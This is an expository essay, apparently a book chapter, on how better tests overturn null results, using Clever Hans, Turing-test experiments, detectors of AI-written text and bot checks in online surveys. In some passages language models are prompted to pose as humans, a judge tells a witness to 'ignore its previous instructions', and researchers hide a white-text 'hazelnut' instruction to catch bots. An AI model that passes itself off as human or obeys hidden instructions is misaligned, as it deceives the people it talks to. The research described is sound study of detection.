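Many textbooks describe Clever Hans but not the horses that failed both a first test and a better one. Psychologists retell his case because a better test changed the verdict and because it teaches students to be careful. A study in which a better test confirms what everyone already believed teaches less and makes a duller story. We therefore cannot learn from famous cases how often better tests overturn null results.

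A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose researchers retest 100 null results with better methods and overturn 10 of them. Textbooks describe nine of the overturned results but only one of the 90 that held up. A student who reads about all of these cases will see null results overturned nine times out of ten, when the true rate is one in ten.

Researchers also tend to retest the null results they already have reason to doubt. Sperry doubted the reports of the 1940s because it was hard to believe that 200 million fibres did nothing, and Pfungst was investigating a horse that seemed to do decimal fractions, which was also hard to believe. Researchers don't build new instruments to compare things they have no reason to think differ, such as two coins from the same mint. Even a complete record of retested null results would therefore probably exaggerate how often the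 others are wrong.

Another bias works in the opposite direction, because a history of discoveries cannot include a difference that every test has missed so far. Art forgery has the same problem. According to the London Review of Books, people can only guess how many fake Modiglianis hang in private American collections, and estimates of over three thousand have not seemed ridiculous. Van Meegeren is famous because he confessed, and we know nothing about any better forgers who kept quiet.

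To measure how often better tests overturn null results, researchers would have to list the null results before anyone knew how the better tests would turn out, then test every item and publish every outcome. They would also have to set an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest difference they would still treat as equivalence, because a sufficiently fine measurement will distinguish almost any two people.

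The historical cases show that experts can look for a difference carefully and in good faith and still miss it, as thirteen observers did with Hans. But these cases do not establish how likely the next null result is to be wrong. To judge that, one has to check whether the particular test has ever detected the kind of difference in question. The touch test has, because it detected the difference in patients with a complete section. The 1904 commission had no evidence that its members could see a movement as small as the one Hans was watching for.

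## When people cannot tell a language model from a person, is there nothing to find?

The touch test for split-brain patients was convincing because it had already detected the deficit in other patients. Jones and Bergen (2026) built a similar check into an experiment on language models, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers. Each person played eight games, four as judge and four as witness. The judge exchanged typed messages with two witnesses at once on a split screen. The judge knew that one witness was another participant and the other a machine, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the human. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

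In each game the machine was either one of three language models (GPT-4.5, Llama-3.1-405B or GPT-4o) or Eliza, a keyword program from the 1960s. If judges could not tell even Eliza from a person, their failure to tell a better program from a person would mean little.

Every language model received a prompt telling it to convince the judge that it was human, along with recent news and a description of the chat window. In some games GPT-4.5 and Llama also received a persona prompt, which *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full. The prompt describes a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and doesn't know much about the world. The model must never end a sentence with a full stop or use an apostrophe for missing letters, should usually reply in fewer than five words, and may use slang such as "ngl" (not gonna lie). Jones and Bergen had tried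 five prompts on seven models beforehand and kept the combinations that worked best, so the models they tested were unusually well prepared to pass as human.

The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Online workers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
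| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| Eliza | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The judges picked the person over Eliza 77 per cent of the time, so the test can detect a difference of that size. GPT-4o is a more relevant check because it is a language model, and the judges identified it just as often. But we can't tell from either result whether these judges would notice a smaller difference between a person and a model posing as one.

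### Why 73 per cent is not a tie

If the messages had carried no information about which witness was the machine, the judges would have been right about half the time however they made their choices. They chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human in 185 of 254 games. A count this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a billion experiments. The judges therefore responded to a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Their d′ was about −0.86.

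Jones and Bergen do not think this means that GPT-4.5 failed a test of indistinguishability, because people also differ in how human they seem to strangers. If two real people competed as witnesses, judges might well pick the same one as the human most of the time. On their account, a judge compares each witness with an idea of how people and machines behave, and GPT-4.5 matched the judges' idea of a person better than most people did.

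This is a good reason to think that GPT-4.5's messages could fall within the human range, but it doesn't show that there was nothing to find. The comparison was also uneven, because GPT-4.5 played the same character in every game while the human witnesses were many different people. A single witty student might beat most of the class in the same way. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

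Llama's 56 per cent, which looks like a null result, combines two different outcomes. Online workers chose Llama in 90 of 139 games, a significant preference. Students chose it in 49 of 108, which is not significantly different from half. The combined figure is close to the usual boundary of significance. The students' result is the clearer null, and it is consistent with judges being right anywhere from 45 to 64 per cent of the time.

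Students may have done better because they could ask one another about campus slang and places to eat. They were also about 18 years younger on average than the online workers. The same model with nearly the same prompt looked more human than people to one group of judges but not to the other.

Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 205 new online workers and 15-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. With the persona prompt, judges chose GPT-5 as the person in 59 per cent of 150 games, which was borderline significant after a correction for running several tests. They chose Eliza only 17 per cent of the time. They again chose Llama 56 per cent of the time, in 84 of 151 games, which did not differ significantly from chance. This result suggests that such judges are right between 36 and 52 per cent of the time. They therefore don't have much skill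 at finding Llama, but they could still have a fairly strong tendency to mistake it for the person. If only accuracy between 45 and 55 per cent counted as equivalent to chance, the result would be undetermined.

### What the answers contained

GPT-4.5's 73 per cent cannot reflect a failure of encoding, since its messages clearly carried information about their source. Llama's 56 per cent could reflect a failure of either encoding or readout. A Turing test alone can't distinguish the two, because it measures only the judge's verdict. *Beyond pass or fail* adds measurements of the texts themselves and of how well a different kind of judge reads them.

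The texts were answers to Strange Stories, a psychological test in which someone reads a short story involving a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding and explains what a character was thinking or doing. In one such story, a girl might warmly thank her aunt for a hat she hates. The researchers paired each machine answer with a human answer to the same story, making 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5. They used only answers that had earned full marks, so that judges could not identify the machine by the quality of its explanation. Each of 3,824 people judged one pair. Half had to pick out the machine's answer and half the human's. Each model also judged the pairs that included its own answers.

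The researchers did not adjust their d′ values for the two-choice format, so the values are about 1.4 times as large as they would be on the scale used earlier. The last column converts them into rough percentages, first for the task of finding the machine and then for the task of finding the human.

| Judges | Source of machine answers | d′ when looking for the machine | d′ when looking for the human | Approximate share correct |
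|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 77% and 72% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 | 65% and 28% |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 66% and 56% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 | 91% and 90% |

Each pair contained one human answer and one machine answer, so identifying either one also identified the other. Yet with GPT-5's answers, people were right about 66 per cent of the time when they looked for the machine and only about 56 per cent when they looked for the human. Both tasks gave people the same information, but the wording of the task changed how well they used it.

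The smallest human score, 0.27, was significantly above zero because 960 people had attempted that task. A study with 36 judges would have missed an advantage of that size about nine times in ten, and the researchers might then have reported that GPT-5 had passed.

As a judge, GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, whether the task was to identify the machine or the human. Answers from models of its generation were longer than people's, so it was fairly good at identifying the machine and much worse than chance at identifying the human.

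The researchers scored every answer on 12 features, including length, punctuation, repetition and typing errors. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that weights each feature and adds up the results to estimate which answer came from the person. The formula was right for 98.3 per cent of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5 per cent of the pairs with GPT-5. People's performance fell much more from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than the formula's did.

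The researchers had collected the 12 features from the explanations that judges gave for their choices, so people can notice all of them. The judges had trouble giving them the right weight. GPT-4 had been recognisable mainly because it wrote too much. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's, and the best remaining signs were denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, but judges still relied heavily on length. Frequent users of chatbots did better when they were looking for the machine, and they gave more weight to punctuation and typing errors.

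The formula had some advantages over the human judges. It had learned from labelled examples, while each person made one choice without any practice. GPT-5 had no labelled examples, but it was judging answers from its own model, whose patterns it may detect easily. All 120 machine answers also came from one model, while the human answers came from dozens of people. A formula might do just as well at picking out one person's answers from a crowd's, because most people have writing habits. Even so, the experiment rules out a failure of encoding, because the answers contained plenty of information about their source. People used only a little of it.

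### The same conversations with different judges

GPT-4 and GPT-5 were not instructed to sound human when they answered the Strange Stories questions, so their answers might have been unusually easy to recognise. Hager and colleagues took a more direct approach by analysing the conversations that had fooled Jones and Bergen's judges. They selected 557 games, leaving out the shortest conversations, and gave the pair of transcripts from each game to various programs, which had to identify the one with the human witness.

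The original human judges of these games were right 54.58 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, was right 77.92 per cent of the time. GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting machine-written text, was right 89.41 per cent of the time when it saw only the witnesses' messages.

The persona prompt accounts for much of the variation. Human judges were right in 69 per cent of games when the machine had no persona, but in only 40 per cent when it had one. Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96 to 59 per cent, and that of GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, fell from 93 to 58, so both did only slightly better than guessing when the machine had a persona. GPTZero did about equally well with and without the persona.

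GPTZero's result is the strongest evidence that the human judges missed something. In the same conversations where they usually took the machine for the human, the messages contained enough information to identify the machine about nine times in ten, so the judges erred by failing to use that information.

GPTZero did much worse with Eliza, which it identified in only 36 of 61 pairs, a score it could easily have got by chance. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified Eliza every time. Hager and colleagues explain that GPTZero looks for statistical patterns typical of popular language models, and Eliza isn't a language model. If GPTZero had been the only judge, its null result would have suggested that a crude program from the 1960s writes like a person. A judge that detects one kind of difference can miss another, even one that is obvious to most people.

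Some computer programs also did badly at this task. DetectGPT, another detector of machine text, was right only 46 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better. GPT-3.5 was right in just 40 per cent of pairs, too few to be explained by chance, so it had detected a difference but, like the human judges, misinterpreted it. A researcher who had tried only DetectGPT and Haiku could have reported that even machines find no difference between the two sources.

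Hager and colleagues warn that the best judges are newer than the models they were judging. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 may have been trained on text by GPT-4.5 and Llama, which would make those older models easier for them to recognise than models of their own generation. The training data may also have included the conversations being judged, because Jones and Bergen put the transcripts online in 2025. Nobody has shown that this happened, but if a judge had memorised the answers, its results would not show how well it can judge a new conversation.

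The comparison with people isn't entirely fair either. The human judges had to think of questions and read two sets of replies within five minutes, while the programs received finished transcripts. But the programs were limited to the questions the humans had asked, and might have done better if they could have asked their own.

### How much training explains

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues compared human and machine judges on a much larger scale, with 72,191 tests and 1,916 human judges. The tests covered six tasks, including conversation, captioning pictures and naming the first word that comes to mind. A judge usually saw one response at a time and said whether a person or a machine had produced it.

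In the conversation task, people recognised human speakers 66 per cent of the time and machines 47 per cent. They therefore mistook machines for humans 53 per cent of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.34, small but above zero.

Zhang and colleagues also trained simple programs as judges. Each program learned to separate human from machine examples using embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. Without seeing the pictures, the program correctly identified 72 per cent of human captions and 83 per cent of machine captions, compared with 67 and 46 per cent for people. In conversation, it was right about two times in three after reading a single sentence, while people had read the whole exchange.

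Some of the programs' lead came from practice. Zhang and colleagues retrained them on the same small number of examples that some human judges had received as feedback. People then did better on captions, the programs did better on word associations, and the two were about equal on conversations. The programs also did slightly worse than people on conversations involving a language model that was missing from the programs' training data. These results show that the texts contain usable differences, but they don't show that a simple program is a better judge in general.

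Of the models, Blenderbot was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the trained program. When it talked to another machine, human judges took it for a person 67 per cent of the time, more often than they did the speakers in real conversations between people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people attend to the meaning of a whole conversation, while the program uses the statistics of single sentences.

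Human judges can differ in the same way. In one group, 33 AI experts recognised machine responses more often than other people did, and recognised human responses about as often. A short round of practice with feedback produced only a slight improvement, which was not statistically significant.

### Whether longer conversations help

In principle, a longer conversation should raise d′, because it gives the judge more evidence. The experiments have not found a steady improvement.

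Jones and Bergen's 15-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages, nearly three times as many as the five-minute ones. Online workers chose Llama 65 per cent of the time after five minutes and 56 per cent after fifteen. The longer conversations may have helped them make fewer mistakes, but a gap of that size could also arise by chance. Within the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than the others.

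In the five-minute games, judges were right more often about Llama in longer conversations, but less often about Eliza. Judges could stop whenever they liked, and someone who spotted Eliza immediately had no reason to continue, so the long games with Eliza probably included more judges who were unsure. This makes it hard to tell from these games whether extra time helps.

Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between conversation length and the accuracy of their machine judges. Opus 4.6's accuracy ranged from 59 to 86 per cent across different lengths but did not rise steadily, though few conversations were very long. When Zhang and colleagues gave people finished conversations to read, accuracy improved only slightly with length, even in exchanges of 48 messages.

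Zhang and colleagues found a clearer effect in live games. Judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 through a phone app, with a limit of 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges, and picked out the machine every time. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI program, and its replies differed from people's in length and timing. The researchers then switched to a version of Llama with its safeguards disabled. In 188 games of up to eight exchanges, judges made mistakes but detected the machine more often as the conversation went on.

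So length seems to help some judges against some machines. It doesn't always help, partly because a judge who misreads a clue, as the Finnish judges did with slang, will probably misread it again and become more confident in the wrong answer.

The judges' questions also matter. In Jones and Bergen's short games, 61 per cent of conversations included small talk about daily life, and only 12 per cent included questions of knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate judges typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because the models' training text contains so many descriptions of how things feel. Jones and Bergen caution that the odd questions may not have been effective in themselves, because better judges may have been more likely to use them.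 If they are effective, two minutes of them could help a judge more than fifteen minutes of questions about hobbies.

### Typing errors and differences of mind

The difference between the messages may come from the witnesses' bodies rather than their thinking. Turing's typed messages hid the players' bodies, but typing errors can still give evidence of a body, because many come from fingers landing on the wrong keys, and a language model has no fingers. Such an error can reveal which witness is a machine without revealing anything about how either one thinks.

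In the Strange Stories experiment, both answers in each pair had earned full marks for explaining what a character was thinking or doing. The formula separated the GPT-5 answers from the human ones mainly by their punctuation and typing errors. It would have worked almost as well if GPT-5 and the people had understood the stories in exactly the same way but typed their answers differently.

A matching style also doesn't show that two minds match. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what problem a system solves, what steps and representations it uses, and what it is physically made of. A machine can resemble a person in one of these respects but not the others. Punctuation is weak evidence about any of them, so a model that learns to put commas where people do doesn't reason more like a person as a result.

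One way to test how much detection depends on style is to change the style and test again. The persona prompt did roughly this, since its rules removed full stops and apostrophes and kept replies short. Excluding games with Eliza, Opus 4.6 identified the machine in about 95 per cent of games without the persona and 59 per cent with it. A page of instructions could therefore change most of what Opus had been using. The prompt also told the model to play a young person with modest knowledge, so not all of the drop came from punctuation. But it would be strange to say that the instructions had given GPT-4.5 or Llama a more human mind.

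Jones and Bergen answer the charge that their models passed the test by using superficial tricks. They argue that superficial faults could make a machine fail, but that tricks alone couldn't make it succeed, since it has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This is only partly convincing, because the human witnesses had no instructions about which style judges expect. A machine with such instructions could win on style whenever both witnesses gave sensible replies. But style would not have been enough without those sensible replies. Eliza would still have been unable to follow a conversation if it had dropped its full stops.

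Some of the clues involve more than spelling. Judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment were especially accurate when they relied on how a witness dealt with questions or on what a witness didn't know. One judge explained that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". A model that wants to pass has to work out which facts an ordinary 19-year-old would lack, and then avoid revealing that it knows them. The models did badly at this kind of planning without a persona prompt. Bergen said in UC San Diego's account that they may be able to seem human without being able to figure out what seeming human requires. Correcting the spelling would not remove this difference in what the systems can work out for themselves.

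Asking a judge which clues it used does not reliably show whether those clues were deep or shallow. *Beyond pass or fail* compared judges' explanations of their choices with the features that actually predicted those choices. People's explanations were imperfect but broadly right. GPT-5 was a much better judge than people were, but its explanations were less accurate. For example, it described rich detail and an analytical tone as signs of a machine, but treated both as signs of a person when making its choices.

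Differences among people could again provide a standard. Researchers could train the same program to tell teenagers' messages from pensioners', and to tell people's messages from a language model's, with the same number of authors on each side. If the model remained much easier to identify than any group of people, researchers would have more reason to look for a cause beyond ordinary variation in writing, though style alone would not show that the model thinks differently.

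The experiment deliberately removed what may be the most interesting difference in the Strange Stories answers, which is how often people and GPT-4 explain a character correctly. In the set collected for GPT-4, people earned full marks for 295 of their 400 answers, and GPT-4 earned them for 119 of its 120. The researchers discarded every answer with a lower mark, so the judges could not use this difference. A judge who saw all the original answers could have learned that a mistaken explanation almost certainly came from a person. This is a difference in performance rather than style. To learn whether people and GPT-4 also reach their correct answers differently, researchers need to measure how they do the task as well as their final answers.

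## Do tests improve faster than machines come to resemble people?

Human judges did little better than guessing in many of Jones and Bergen's conversations, yet a commercial detector later found the machine in about nine out of ten. That looks like an improvement in the test. People also scored lower on GPT-5's answers than on GPT-4's, which looked like the machine becoming more like people. News reports of either kind of result tend not to separate the sensitivity of the test from the size of the difference between the machine and people.

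### Two quantities in one result

If a test becomes more sensitive, judges might detect a language model after failing to detect its predecessor, even though the newer model writes more like a person. Similarly, kitchen scales that detect only differences of 5 grams or more would show no difference between two letters that differ by 4 grams. A balance that can detect 1 gram would show a difference between two other letters that differ by only 2 grams.

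The table shows what can happen between one year and the next.

| Test | Machine | If the first year found no difference | If the first year found a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No difference again, except by luck | A difference again, except by luck |
| Better | Unchanged | A difference may appear | A difference again, and a clearer one |
| Unchanged | Closer to people | No difference again, except by luck | The difference may disappear |
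| Better | Closer to people | A difference may appear if the test improved enough | The difference may disappear if the machine improved enough |

If one study finds no difference between a machine and people but a later study does, the test may have improved, it may have improved faster than the machine did, or one of the two results may have been a fluke. New models also do not always resemble people more than older ones did. GPT-4 already explained the characters in Strange Stories correctly more often than people did, so further gains in accuracy would make it less like them.

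*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, a 2025 experiment on pictures of celebrities, suggests in its discussion that viewing conditions probably affect whether people can spot a generated picture. The word "indistinguishable" can obscure this because it seems to describe only what the machine produces.

Researchers can hold the machine constant by giving different judges the same finished transcripts. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues did this in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), using 500 conversations from an earlier Turing test. Half had a human witness, and the rest had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Eliza. Judges saw one witness at a time, so guessing would be right half the time.

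| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| The people who originally asked the questions | 64.8% |
| Students reading the transcripts | 48.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4% |
| GPT-4 | 36.4% |
| A program that measures how predictable the witness's words are | 62% |
| A program that compares the witness's words with slightly altered versions | 69% |

The conversations were the same throughout, so the whole spread from 31 to 69 per cent comes from the judges. The two programs' scores are flattering, because Rathi and colleagues chose the cut-off points that worked best on these very transcripts. The students also came from a different population from the original judges, so their lower score may not be due only to reading instead of asking. (A later passage in the paper gives their accuracy as 58.2 per cent.)

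GPT-4 became a better judge of the same conversations when it read the transcripts in sequence and could look back at its earlier verdicts. It judged 58 per cent of a sample of 50 correctly, although nobody told it which verdicts had been right. Existing transcripts can't show whether better questions would have helped, however, because the questions have already been asked.

### How much judges can learn

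Goodman expected people to get better at seeing differences with practice. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 254 Czech speakers. Each reader saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. A person had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4o had written the other as a continuation of the same original text.

Some readers, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been right. They picked correctly 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for readers without feedback. Both groups read passages from the same collection, so the gap came from a change in the judges. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 per cent with each trial. At that rate, a reader who began by guessing would be right about 73 per cent of the time by the twentieth trial.

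The readers were not told what to look for. Those who got no feedback relied heavily on the assumption that the more readable passage was the human one, and they were right less than half the time when they felt most certain. Feedback made readers rely less on readability and largely removed their false certainty. Readers without feedback had misread the evidence, as the Finnish judges misread slang.

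Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found much better judges. They took articles from American newspapers and magazines and had language models write others with the same titles. Five people first judged 30 articles of each kind. The four who did not use language models for writing correctly identified 57 per cent of GPT-4o's articles but also wrongly labelled about 52 per cent of the human ones as machine-written, which gives a d′ of only about 0.1. The fifth, who edited text from language models every day, made almost no mistakes.

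Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with backgrounds like that of the best judge, and they did about as well. On average, these five frequent users identified 93 per cent of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the human ones, which gives a d′ of roughly 3.2. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, which included some by other models.

Much of that success came from combining their votes. Individually, the five were right about 91 per cent of the time. If five such judges made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would misjudge about two articles in 300. Testing them on 300 articles gives a good estimate of their own accuracy, but five people are a small sample of frequent users. The five used the models for tasks such as editing and copywriting, so skill with language may also explain some of their success.

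Other evidence on experience is mixed. Frequent chatbot users were better at identifying the machine in the Strange Stories experiment. But Milička and colleagues found no significant effect of how often readers used AI, whether or not readers received feedback, and Rathi and colleagues found no significant link between students' accuracy and their chatbot use.

These findings are also null results, and the Czech one is compatible with a large effect. If a reader without feedback at one end of the eight-point scale of AI use is right 55 per cent of the time, the confidence interval includes accuracies from 37 to 76 per cent for an otherwise similar reader at the other end. The scale also covered every kind of use. The weak judges in the American study included people who used language models, but not for writing. People who edit a model's prose every day may learn its patterns in a way that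 people who ask it for recipes do not.

### The same judges and newer machines

Russell and colleagues also gave their five frequent users articles by newer models. One of them had caught 26 of the 30 articles by GPT-4o, but caught only 5 of 30 by o1-pro, a later model from the same company, and none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote with instructions to sound more human. This judge had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer.

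The five judges' average detection rate fell from 93 per cent for GPT-4o's articles to 74 per cent for the disguised ones. But their majority vote still caught all 30 disguised articles, because four of the five judges caught most of them. GPTZero, a single automated detector, caught all 30 of GPT-4o's articles, 23 of o1-pro's and 14 of the disguised ones. A panel whose judges work in different ways may therefore remain an effective test for longer than any one of its members.

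In a similar case, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed people photographs of real faces and faces generated by the program StyleGAN3. Ordinary viewers judged the generated faces to be real more often than the real ones (d′ of about −0.5). Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, performed at chance.

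Other participants had five minutes of training first. They saw examples of faults, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then practised with feedback. After training, super-recognisers had a d′ of 0.74, while ordinary viewers had a d′ of −0.07, which did not differ significantly from zero.

After training, ordinary viewers scored at about chance, which was an improvement because untrained viewers had reliably scored below chance. Anyone who saw only the trained group's score might conclude that the training had failed, or that the generated faces had no detectable differences from real ones.

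According to Gray and colleagues, their untrained viewers probably did worse than those in earlier studies because StyleGAN3 makes more realistic faces than the program it replaced. This is plausible, but the studies also used different viewers and pictures, so the lower scores may not be due to the program alone. The training depends on visible faults and would stop working if a later program no longer made them.

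Gray and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Bray and others that found no significant benefit from three kinds of training. The trained groups were right about 60 per cent of the time and the untrained group 51 per cent. That gap of about nine points is close to the ten-point gain reported as a success in another experiment, so the study is weak evidence that training doesn't help.

### Questions about a human life

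Some philosophers and psychologists have looked for questions that would still distinguish machines from people however much machines improved. The psychologist Robert French proposed the best-known kind in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). People form associations between ideas over a lifetime, mostly without noticing, and French calls a question subcognitive if the answer reveals these associations.

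For example, an interrogator might ask how good "Flugly" would be as the name of a child's teddy bear, and then as the surname of a glamorous film star. The invented word suggests "snugly" and "cuddly" but also "ugly", so most people would probably accept it for the bear and reject it for the star. The interrogator might also ask for ratings of purses as weapons or pine boughs as mattresses.

French's test works as follows:

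1. Before the game, the interrogator puts 50 to 100 such questions to a sample of people and averages their ratings.
2. During the game, she puts the same questions to both witnesses.
3. She picks as the human whichever witness comes closer to the averages.

The interrogator could also measure reaction times, since people recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread". French thought a machine would always fail unless it had experienced the world as people do. French (2000) added in *Peeking behind the screen* that such questions could detect even physical differences between the witnesses.

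French thought this made the Turing test a poor test of intelligence. He imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there agree that a machine flies only if they can never tell it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters fail this test, and so would bats. French's complaint is fair if the question is whether a machine is intelligent, but to judge whether it is equivalent to a person, we need a test that only a person could pass.

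In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied that a computer without a body could answer a sample of French's questions. His program searched about 350 million web pages and measured how often words appeared near one another. In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French and Labiouse (2001) tried it on new questions. It rated "John" as the best of 20 common first names for both a father and a mother. Its ratings of the 20 names for fathers and for mothers had a correlation of 0.99. Words for mothers and fathers tend to appear in the same texts, so counting nearby words was not enough to distinguish them.

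French and Labiouse also argued that a clever interrogator could expose the machine even if its program improved. She could try all her questions on the program beforehand and drop those it answered like a person. This method would fail only if no questions were left.

This is an effective way to build a more sensitive test for one particular machine, but it can also produce false differences. Suppose a machine's associations matched people's perfectly. If the interrogator tried 1,000 questions and kept those with a significant difference at the 5 per cent level, she would keep about 50 by chance, and they would not help her in the game. To find out which questions work, she has to try them again with fresh answers.

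Current language models make far better use of text than Turney's program did, and few people would expect one to recommend "John" for a mother. But answering obvious questions sensibly is easier than matching people's average ratings on a hundred strange ones. In Zhang and colleagues' word-association task, trained programs were better than people at telling machines' words from people's. This suggests those models' associations differed from people's, even if human judges had trouble noticing.

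A question that tests whether a machine has a body can stop being a good test once its answer is published. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), French asked readers to press their palms together with the middle fingers folded down so that the knuckles touched, and then to part the other fingers in pairs. Most people can hardly move their ring fingers. A computer has no fingers to try this with, but it can learn the answer from any text that describes the result. French's method might still work, but the interrogator would then need an experiment that nobody has written about.

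### Checks that stop working

Psychologists who run surveys online now need such questions, because participants can have a language model fill in their answers. In 2024 Rodriguez and Oppenheimer proposed psychological tasks for detecting bots. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), Rilla, Werner and colleagues cite that work when they warn of a "perpetual arms race" between researchers and models.

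Rilla and colleagues used several checks in one of their own studies. Software that monitors how visitors behave on a web page gave about 2.7 per cent of participants a suspicious score. The researchers also hid an instruction to use the word "hazelnut", written in white text that only a program would normally read. Sixteen participants included the word, but only two of them had a suspicious score. Several participants who had passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers.

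Each check therefore missed cases that another caught, and passing all of them did not show that a participant had answered without help. None of the checks gives a reliable count of the bots, because a person can paste in an answer from a language model.

Tests that use stories about false beliefs have a similar history. In the usual version, someone finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. A child who understands other minds will say that the person expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 gave this answer in early 2023. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the story, such as making the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn. The model still said the person believed the bag contained chocolate.

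A model that had only learned the usual pattern would say "chocolate" both times, so the new version tested GPT-3.5 the way 13 × 17 tested Ben. But later models can learn from an altered story once it is published, so success on Ullman's versions today would be weaker evidence of understanding than success in 2023 would have been.

In November 2025, Rilla and colleagues still listed modified stories of this kind as a possible check, but warned that checks that work on some models may not work on others. GPT-3.5's failure in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how a 2026 model would do. To use the stories now, researchers would have to write new alterations and test them on current models and on people, since people may also overlook a detail like a transparent bag.

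### Why both sides seem to be winning

Tests mostly catch up in one kind of comparison and machines in another, so the record doesn't support the claim that either always does.

Researchers who re-examine old material are testing output that the machine can no longer improve. The 500 transcripts will never become more human, just as van Meegeren's paintings never became more like Vermeer's. New methods can only add to the differences earlier judges found, unless there are no more to find, so people who follow this kind of work will see tests catching up.

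An old test stays the same when researchers give it to a new machine. The machine's training text may already include the test's questions and the usual mistakes, and developers may have worked on exactly those mistakes. Anyone who follows this kind of work will see machines catching up with people.

To compare the two rates, researchers would have to test old and new machines with both old and new methods. If judges using the old method do worse on the new machine than on the old one, the drop measures the machine's progress. If judges using the new method do better on the old machine than judges using the old method, the gain measures the test's progress. Few experiments so far come close to this design, and even the five frequent users may have learned something between batches of articles.

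A permanent test could provide some of the missing evidence. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into anonymous group conversations, in which everyone had to say who was human. They propose running such a test continuously as models and judges' strategies change. If both change at once, we can't tell from the scores alone which changed more. Keeping one old model in every round would help, because any change in how often people detect it would have to come from the people.

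Even that would give a rate of progress for only one kind of conversation. A model could become harder to detect in small talk while its ratings of invented names stayed as odd as before. Tests don't all measure the same difference between machines and people, so machines can become harder to detect with one test and easier to detect with another in the same year.

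## Can tests of how a task is done reveal what the answers hide?

The teacher could have told Anna and Ben apart using only times-table questions if she had timed their answers. Suppose Anna works out 7 × 8 by adding seven eights. That takes her longer than 3 × 8, which needs fewer additions. Ben recalls both answers, so he should need about the same time for each. This difference in timing would suggest that they reach the same answers in different ways.

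This is still a behavioural test, but the teacher is now looking for traces of the method as well as for correct answers.

### When two programs give the same answers

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways in which programs can match. They are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, takes an example from Flanagan, another writer on the subject. A program turns any whole number n into:

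(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

A program that computes n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) returns the numbers 1 to 5 unchanged, because one of the brackets is zero, but it turns 6 into 126 and 7 into 727. A second program does the same multiplication and then adds 2n − n instead of n. The two programs give the same answer for every input, but the second doubles n and then subtracts n, which the first never does. Two programs are strongly equivalent only if each intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other and both go through these states in the same order.

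Weak equivalence is full behavioural equivalence when only the answers count as behaviour. Strong equivalence is a strict form of process equivalence, and it is harder to establish in people because nobody can read their program. Pylyshyn discusses the available evidence, including response time, in *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), a chapter of his book on computation and the mind. If two systems follow the same procedure, a problem that needs more steps in one should also need more steps in the other, and extra steps usually take extra time.

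Errors are also evidence of how someone does a task. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column will answer 35 to 52 − 27. Pylyshyn describes research that explained children's "silly mistakes" in subtraction by many such detailed rules, without timing anyone. Researchers can also ask people to think aloud, though he warns that people leave out steps and make up reasons afterwards.

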